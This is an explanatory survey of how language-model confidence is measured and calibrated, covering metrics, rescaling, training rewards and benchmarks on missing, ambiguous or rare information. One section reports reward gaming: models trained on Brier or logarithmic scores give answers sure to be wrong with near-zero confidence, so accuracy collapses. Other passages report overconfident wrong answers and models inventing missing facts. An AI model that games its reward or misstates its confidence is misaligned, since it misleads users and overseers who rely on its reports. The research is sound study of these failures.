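# Calibrating language-model confidence when information is missing, distracting or rare

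## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some of its answers to factual questions are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as fluently as the right ones. Anyone deciding which answers to check therefore also needs the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct.

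Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with how often the answers turn out to be right. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Write c for the confidence and Y for the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Calibration then requires

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the model uses. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its share of correct answers, and underconfident when it falls short. The property belongs to a collection of answers, since a single answer at 80% is simply right or wrong. A model can therefore be calibrated over one collection of questions and badly off over another. Three kinds of question cause particular trouble: those that lack a fact the answer depends on, those that arrive with distracting material, and those about subjects that rarely appear in the training data.

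Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model that is right 70% of the time could attach "70%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the number would not help tell good answers from bad. Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability of its confidence to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

### Four ways to read confidence from a model

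The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single letter. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, found that this probability separates right from wrong multiple-choice answers well, and better as models get stronger, across the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families and Mistral 7B. Free-form answers are harder to assess this way because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", split the probability between them, and every added word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Kapoor and colleagues corrected for length and still found that the probability of the wording generally failed to predict correctness.

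Written reasoning makes token probabilities unreliable as a measure of confidence in a different way. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, encountered this problem in a preplanned comparison and relied on the models' stated numerical confidence instead.

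Another readout presents the finished answer to the model and asks whether it is correct. The confidence is the probability of the reply "True" as a share of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The reply is one token long, so the many possible phrasings of the original answer no longer matter.

One can also ask the model for a number, as in "Confidence: 90%". This works with any model, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities. But the numbers are coarse. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the figures from non-reasoning chat models were multiples of five. Verbal expressions of confidence are worse than numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and had them choose among seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually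 certain". The models mostly chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but stronger phrases did not reliably correspond to higher probabilities. Giving the models the key figures directly did not fix this. A phrase like "very likely" can therefore add its own error to any error in the underlying number.

The remaining method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. If seven of ten samples mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%. This method requires extra computation. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten samples per question and then needed a second model to compare their meanings.

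### Three scores and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

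Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(c of a correct answer > c of an incorrect answer) + ½ · Pr(tie)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

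Suppose a model gives 20 answers, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and six are correct in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so ECE is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is 0.285. For AUROC, the 12 correct and 8 incorrect answers form 96 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 24 pairs and lower confidence in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.5, which means the two confidence levels don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

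The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating easier answers from harder ones, plus a term fixed by overall accuracy. In the example, these are 0.045, 0 and 0.24. If the model had given every answer 60% confidence, the penalty would be zero and the score would fall to 0.24, but its confidence would still not separate easier answers from harder ones. A low Brier score does not necessarily mean good calibration, because the fixed term is smaller for a more accurate model, provided the model is right more than half the time.

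ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses and whether they have equal width or equal numbers of answers. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report average confidence minus accuracy as well.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tried all four readouts on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection:

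| Readout | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Stated number | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |

Agreement does best on both measures. Token probabilities rank answers much better here than Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest, probably because a trivia answer is usually a short name with few alternative phrasings. The stated confidence ranks answers little better than chance.

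There is also a theoretical argument for sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text, and found their agreement-based confidence well calibrated on open-ended questions. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its samples on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability in all such cases would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have made this adjustment if it is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn when the model's internal state, before the first word, already determines how likely it is to give each answer. The paper fully proves one step of this argument and supports the others with weaker theorems and experiments.

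The account also predicts that calibration should fail in two cases. The first is when a model reasons step by step before answering, because its answer is hard to foresee at the start. The second is after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs and no longer pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in text. Experiments on four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), confirmed both predictions. The models that most people use have gone through such tuning and often reason before answering, so they may not have the calibration that base models acquire as a by-product of their training.

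### Rescaling confidence after the fact

The easiest way to improve calibration is to adjust the model's confidence scores without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence, z = ln(c / (1 − c)), by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. Platt scaling replaces z with a·z + b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the observed accuracies. All three methods need a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, held back 2,000 examples for temperature scaling.

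In the 20-answer example, a temperature of about 5.4 lowers the 90% group's confidence to 60%, which matches its accuracy, but it also lowers the 60% group's confidence to 52%. Isotonic regression sets both groups to 60% and reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.5 with either method.

Adjusting every confidence with the same increasing function f leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, and cᵢ > cⱼ implies f(cᵢ) > f(cⱼ). (Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values into ties, and temperature scaling over three or more answer options can shift the order of different questions a little, because the result also depends on the probabilities of the rejected options.) The token probabilities in the table above are therefore well suited to rescaling, since they rank answers well but their values are inaccurate. Rescaling the stated confidences could fix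 their average, but they would still be little help in deciding which answers to trust.

### Scoring rules as a training reward

To improve the ranking, one has to change what the model produces. Several groups do so by training models to state better numbers, and they rely on proper scoring rules: scores whose expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports q, the expected penalty is

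p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, so the penalty is smallest at q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.33 if it reports 90%. The logarithmic score is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one. It is also best on average when q = p, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

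Trouble starts when the same reward also shapes the answer. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model does best at p(1 − p) = 0, and it can always get there by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for correctness. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

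R = y − (q − y)²

and for a model that reports q = p its expected value works out to p². That rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to report its true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The modified version leaves out some of the needed paragraphs. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six datasets that the model had not trained on, the average ECE started at 0.40, rose to 0.46 after training for correctness alone and fell to 0.21 with the combined reward, which is still a large error.

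The choice of reward can greatly affect accuracy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score alone and with the logarithmic score alone, and in both cases accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset. Adding one point for a correct answer does not fix the logarithmic reward. When the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right, it still earns more on average by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting confidence near zero. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, this combined reward cut accuracy from 21% to 2%, and some responses became just "Unknown" with confidence 0. Damani and colleagues' reward kept accuracy at about 20%.

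Bani-Harouni and colleagues can use the logarithmic score safely because they reward only the confidence the model gives after its answer is fixed. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. Rescaling could not have produced the gain in AUROC. The improvement in calibration carried over unevenly to other subjects. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but barely changed on commonsense questions (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although the ranking improved there.

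Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reach a similar end without reinforcement learning. After the answer, they read off the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0% to 100%, and minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · (y − i/100)²

This loss, averaged over outcomes, is lowest when all the weight is on the percentage nearest the true chance of being right. Training on HotpotQA cut the average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. These training results all come from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

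### How well calibrated recent models are

Most tests of calibration can check a stated probability only against right-or-wrong outcomes. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to compare it with a known probability. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the actual chance that the guess falls within that margin. A wider margin makes the task easier without otherwise changing it. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

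The confidence of the eleven models tested changed too little with difficulty. At a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. At twenty years, it was 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Any confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will produce it. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025, and Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, at 0.267. Across the full set of tests, which also covered trivia, science, logic and reading comprehension, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

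Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Results for their successors are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Part of the gap between models must come from differences in accuracy, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

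A strong model is not necessarily well calibrated, and two leading models can differ widely on the same questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that look up evidence before they answer, and found GPT-5.6 Sol clearly overconfident. On the undisturbed version of the questions, the model gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version and spread its confidence over a wider range. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder task. It chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. Its stated chances ranked the conjectures it could resolve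 above the others with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

### What a pooled score can hide

GPT-o3's average confidence on LifeEval was 54.1%, almost equal to its average score of 54.2%. The averages were close because the model was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and these errors cancelled out. Its overconfidence rose with difficulty.

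Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel completely in ECE. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common subjects and 100 about rare ones, all at 80% confidence, and gets 90 of the common questions and 70 of the rare ones right. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so its ECE is zero. Scored separately, though, the model is underconfident by ten points on common subjects and overconfident by ten on rare ones. Someone who relies on it for rare subjects will see 30 errors per 100 answers instead of the 20 that 80% confidence implies. Lin and colleagues found the same masking in records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

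Rescaling cannot repair this. Every one of the 200 answers carries the same 80%, so any function of that number moves all of them together. The remedy has to draw on something that tells the groups apart, and the standard has to hold within each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p, group) = p

Questions with missing information, distracting prompts or rare subjects each form a group of this kind. When a question lacks a needed fact, the right confidence depends on the evidence the model is given as well as on the question. Distractors, which are passages in the prompt that do not help or that point to a wrong answer, can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts. Rare subjects belong to the long tail, the very many people, places and facts that each appear only a few times in training data. For these subjects, a measure of popularity can supply information that the confidence itself lacks.

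## Questions that lack needed facts

When a question lacks information needed to answer it, the right level of confidence depends on what is missing. Four situations are easy to confuse because a careful person would hesitate in all of them.

### Four kinds of gap

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Even complete information about the drug gives a model no basis for a particular dose. The model's confidence in any one dose should equal the chance that the dog has the matching weight, which is small. Once the owner adds the weight, confidence should rise to nearly 100%, because the model only has to multiply.

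A question can also leave the asker's intention unclear. The answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game in the series the asker means. Even if a model can answer correctly for every game, its confidence has to allow for the chance that its answer is about the wrong one.

Other questions have no known answer, and adding detail to them would not help. If the evidence favours no candidate answer, a model should have little confidence in any of them, though it may be very confident that nobody knows the answer. A confident guess is reasonable when the evidence favours one answer, as with an unproved conjecture that mathematicians have good grounds to believe. However, nobody can check whether such guesses are calibrated until someone settles the questions.

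Every option in a multiple-choice question may be wrong. A model should then give each option zero confidence, even if it knows the right answer. Some methods of measuring confidence cannot produce this result. For example, if a program rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to 1, at least one option always receives 25% or more.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a patient's findings leave four possible diagnoses, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The best single answer is the first diagnosis, with 40% confidence. A model that gives this answer with 90% confidence is overconfident by 50 percentage points, even if the diagnosis turns out to be right for this patient. Over many patients with the same findings, 60% of its answers would be wrong. Its expected Brier penalty would be 0.49, compared with 0.24 for the same answer at 40% confidence.

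The findings limit confidence to 40%, so more medical knowledge would not raise it, but a further test could. If a test ruled out the diagnoses at 30% and 20% and did not help distinguish between the other two, the remaining 40% and 10% would rescale to 80% and 20%, and confidence in the same answer should double. The right confidence therefore depends on the evidence state, meaning the question together with the evidence available at that moment.

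The 40% is an average over the facts that are missing. Write v for the visible evidence and h for a possible state of the hidden facts. The confidence that an answer a deserves is then

P(a | v) = Σₕ P(a | v, h) · P(h | v)

For real patients, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating small worlds in which a fixed rule determines the outcome from the full set of facts. The model reads a memo that leaves out some facts, so all the uncertainty comes from the omissions, and the sum above gives the exact probability. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, whose true chance of default is 12.3%. Each world comes in three versions that hide progressively more facts. For each test case, Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes.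 GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities in simulated peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in credit risk and in an audit of whether an AI system had leaked a secret.

### When the question itself is unclear

A similar sum covers unclear intentions. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. With d for a possible reading of the question q,

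P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

Suppose a model is 60% confident that the user means Fallout 76 and 95% sure that this game takes place in Appalachia. If no other reading leads to Appalachia, its confidence in that answer should be 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. A model that knew which game the user meant, but only half remembered its setting, might also arrive at 57%. The first model should ask the user which game they mean and the second should look the game up, but the number alone doesn't show which is needed.

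Cole and colleagues tested which confidence measures survive ambiguity, using Google's PaLM model. For the ambiguous datasets, they showed PaLM examples in which an unclear question is first rewritten as a clear one and then answered. They compared token probability with repetition, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer, and with diversity, which was one minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. They also tried asking the model whether its answer was true, but this ranked answers worst on clear questions, and they dropped it for the ambiguous ones. The clear questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and the ambiguous test was AmbigQA, built from the same collection:

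| Measure | AUROC, clear questions | ECE, clear questions | AUROC, AmbigQA | ECE, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.843 | 0.141 | 0.731 | 0.316 |
| Repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 0.821 | 0.120 |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 0.152 | 0.767 | 0.114 |

Token probability did well on clear questions but badly on the ambiguous ones in AmbigQA, while repetition, the frequency of an answer across samples, did about equally well on both. Sampling draws different readings of a question as well as different answers, so an answer's frequency can approximate its total probability across all readings. The probability of a single output covers only one reading, and it shrinks with every word the model uses to spell out that reading. When the system had to stay at 80% accuracy and abstain on everything else, Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, could answer 52.9% of the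 AmbigQA questions using repetition but only 27.3% using token probability.

Because of how answers were graded, these results are only weak evidence about P(d | q), the chance that the model understood the asker. Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reading of the question. Their stricter grading checked the answer only against the reading the model had chosen. A model that confidently described the wrong Fallout game could get full marks under either method. PaLM also could not reliably recognise ambiguous questions. The best method was right 58% of the time, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

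Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, graded answers to ambiguous questions much more harshly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. For the last kind, they counted only a request for clarification as correct. They tested 16 confidence measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. All 16 ranked answers less well when the ambiguous questions were added to the clear ones. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one, the score for agreement among samples fell from 0.511 to 0.358, token probability from 0.580 to 0.438, and stated confidence from 0.611 to 0.422.

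The models almost never asked for clarification. They answered one reading of the question, and repeated samples agreed because they used the same reading. In the formula, this amounts to treating P(d | q) as 1 for that reading. Questions with several valid answers produce the reverse error, because agreement can be low even when the answers are correct. For example, if a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and names each half the time, its samples show only 50% agreement, although every answer is right.

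Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the grading. Agreement among a model's answers is a fair guide to whether an answer fits some reading of the question, but a poor way to tell when the model may have misunderstood what the asker meant. Prompting may also contribute, since Cole and colleagues' examples encouraged PaLM to consider different readings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a proof that agreement is guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when nothing else, such as ambiguity, makes the answers vary. It also found that estimating ambiguity separately helps predict errors, even on clear questions.

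Asking a model directly is not a reliable way to estimate whether a question is ambiguous. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-2-70B was asked this, its accuracy on three datasets was between 47% and 54%, about the same as guessing. The researchers then had the model list every plausible answer, repeated the request several times, and trained a small classifier on how often each answer came up, starting from six labelled examples. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. A few answers that keep recurring suggest that the question has several readings, while many answers that each appear rarely suggest that the model doesn't know. The researchers made confidence in an answer proportional to its share of the samples multiplied by the estimated probability that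 the question is clear, so agreement counts for less when the question looks ambiguous. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces the ambiguity to particular words in the question, which could help a system decide what to ask about.

### Whether models hold back

Abstention means declining to answer, with or without asking for more information. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test it on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They selected 17 of the datasets from 82 existing ones and made the other three from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark covers six scenarios: missing context, unclear intent, unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since the model's training, and questions of personal opinion. They tested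 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in three sizes. A smaller model classified each response as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

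Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. They often invented the missing fact and continued. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate still, but it abstained about as often on one set of word problems and less often on another. Longer reasoning had mixed effects on o1.

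The developers of Tülu 3, an open model series, released a version after each stage of training, so researchers can measure each stage's effect on abstention. Learning from example responses and from comparisons between better and worse responses improved abstention in most scenarios, but not when context was missing. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, then reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only definite, correct answers teaches a model always to give one. Missing-premise training, which uses questions with a needed fact removed, is meant to counter that habit. A simpler measure, a standing instruction listing when to abstain, raised recall without causing much unnecessary abstention. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe today's leading systems.

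These scores measure whether a model decides to abstain. Suppose it does so whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Reasoning training could reduce abstention by raising confidence, which would mean more overconfidence, or by lowering the threshold, which would make the model readier to answer at the same confidence. Recall alone cannot distinguish the two. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the written reasoning often expressed doubt before a definite final answer, as a lower threshold would produce. This may explain why Michael and colleagues found reasoning models much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, where the models had to state a number. The tasks also differ, because LifeEval questions supply all the information needed to work out the right probability.

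A model that always abstained would have perfect abstention recall but would be useless. In the diagnosis example, a model that gives the leading diagnosis with 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it could pass or fail an abstention test depending on whether the judge counts its caveat as abstaining.

### A medical test that records confidence

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and recorded the models' stated confidence as well as their choices. In one experiment, they added a warning to the question. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if unsure.

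| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 83.6% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 68.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 49.6% | 98.7% | 97.1% |

This experiment kept every clinical detail in the questions, so it does not support Tahermazandarani and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is insensitive to the loss of clinical information. The models were also about as accurate as before, so a calibrated model's confidence should barely have dropped. The table does show that four of the five models were overconfident from the start. Mistral-7B was the most overconfident, with nearly 99% confidence and 50% accuracy. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident.

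In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
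| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The published figures for Llama-3-8B conflict. Elsewhere the study puts its wrong answers at 79.8%, which is fewer than its confident wrong answers.)

Every model chose a wrong medical answer more often than it abstained. Compared with the original questions, average confidence fell by about 12 points for GPT-5 and 3 to 5 points for the two GPT-4o models, but rose for the two open models. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, so ranking the two by abstention alone would mislead anyone concerned about such errors.

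All the medical options in the experiment were wrong, but the question text was intact, so no clinical facts were missing. A model that knew the answer could see that it was not among the options, and "None of these" would have been the accurate reply. "Insufficient information" is arguably false, which may explain some of the low abstention rates. Still, confidence near 100% in a wrong option is a failure however the experiment is interpreted.

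The two open models' stated confidence was far higher than their token-probability confidence. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97.0%, while its token probability for the chosen letter averaged 28.0%, close to the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. GPT-4o was high on both measures, averaging 86.3% for stated confidence and 88.3% for token probability.

### Why sufficiency is a matter of degree

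Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, answering with the help of passages fetched from a document collection. One way to try to prevent overconfidence is to check first whether the passages contain enough information and abstain if they don't. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how well such a check would work.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. People labelled 115 difficult examples by this definition, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of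 their labels. Joren and colleagues then used it to label questions from three datasets, including Musique, whose questions require combining several facts. It labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions.

Leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues identify eight reasons. The model may have learned the answer in training. It may guess well on a yes-or-no question or among a few options, or pick the intended reading of an ambiguous question. An incomplete passage may supply the piece the model lacked, or the model may infer a missing link or work through a long chain of lists. In some cases the sufficiency label or the grading was wrong.

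A yes-or-no label of sufficiency is therefore a poor guide to when to answer and how confident to be. A system that refuses whenever the label is "insufficient" discards many correct answers, and one that is highly confident whenever the label is "sufficient" will often be overconfident, because the models also gave wrong answers from sufficient context. The label also does not show how strongly the evidence favours the best answer. Findings that leave four diagnoses at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% are insufficient for a definite answer, and so are findings that leave two diagnoses at 90% and 10%, but confidence in the best answer should be 40% in the first case and 90% in the second.

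Retrieved passages can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without the passages and on 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is good, because the passages help the models answer more questions correctly, but the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

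The label was more useful when Joren and colleagues combined it with the model's own confidence. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns weighted inputs into a probability, to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and had the system abstain when the risk was too high. When the system answered only the HotpotQA questions it was surest of, Gemma 27B's accuracy on them was over 10% higher than with confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the fitted weight on the label was zero and the combination gave no benefit. This method corrects confidence from outside the model, whereas SuffiCE, a training method, aims to make the model's own confidence follow the evidence.

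## Training confidence to track the available evidence

A model that searches for information has to re-estimate its chance of being correct after every search, and a confidence correction that works at one stage can fail at the next. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) tested this on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue by fitting an isotonic correction to the confidence that three models stated before seeing any passages, then applying the same correction as passages arrived in three batches. For Mistral Small 4, the correction cut ECE from 0.442 to 0.025 before any passages arrived, but raised it from 0.154 to 0.230 after the third batch. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B showed the same reversal, though the final increase was only about 0.02. The passages had made the models more accurate, so a correction based on answers without evidence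 probably lowered their confidence too far.

### What calibration requires when the evidence changes

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) set a standard for confidence across evidence states. They keep the answering model fixed and ask how often it would answer correctly from a given state x. This is the state's success probability:

p*(x) = Pr(a sampled answer is correct | x)

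The model has to give its confidence c(x) before it answers, while it can still look for more evidence. Success probability depends on the model as well as the evidence, since an incomplete passage may be enough for a model that remembers the missing fact.

Evidence-state calibration has two requirements. Among all states that receive confidence c, the average success probability must be c. Between any two states s and t of the same problem, confidence must also change by as much as success does:

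c(xₜ) − c(xₛ) ≈ p*(xₜ) − p*(xₛ)

If confidence weren't required to change with the evidence, a model could ignore the evidence and still be calibrated. Suppose a problem has two equally common states, with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the model gives both a confidence of 0.5. The model is calibrated because success averages 0.5 across the two states. But its confidence differs from the true probability by 0.4 in each state, for a mean squared error of 0.16.

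Li and colleagues split this error into two parts. For problem i, let c̄ᵢ and p̄ᵢ be the average confidence and success probability over its mᵢ states. Let δₛₜ be the change in confidence from s to t minus the change in success. Then

mean of (c − p*)² = meanᵢ (c̄ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)² + meanᵢ [ (1 / 2mᵢ²) · Σₛₜ δₛₜ² ]

The sum covers all ordered pairs of states, and each problem counts in proportion to its number of states. The term with the averages measures error in the overall level of confidence for each problem, and the term with δ measures error in how confidence changes across a problem's states.

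In the example, average confidence and average success are both 0.5, so the error in level is zero. From the weaker state to the stronger one, confidence changes by 0 and success by 0.8, so δ is −0.8 in that direction and 0.8 in the other. The error within the problem is therefore (0.64 + 0.64) / 8 = 0.16, which is the total error. A different constant confidence would not reduce this part. If confidence were 0 in the weaker state and 0.8 in the stronger one, it would change by the same amount as success, and the only error would be 0.01, because average confidence would be too low by 0.1.

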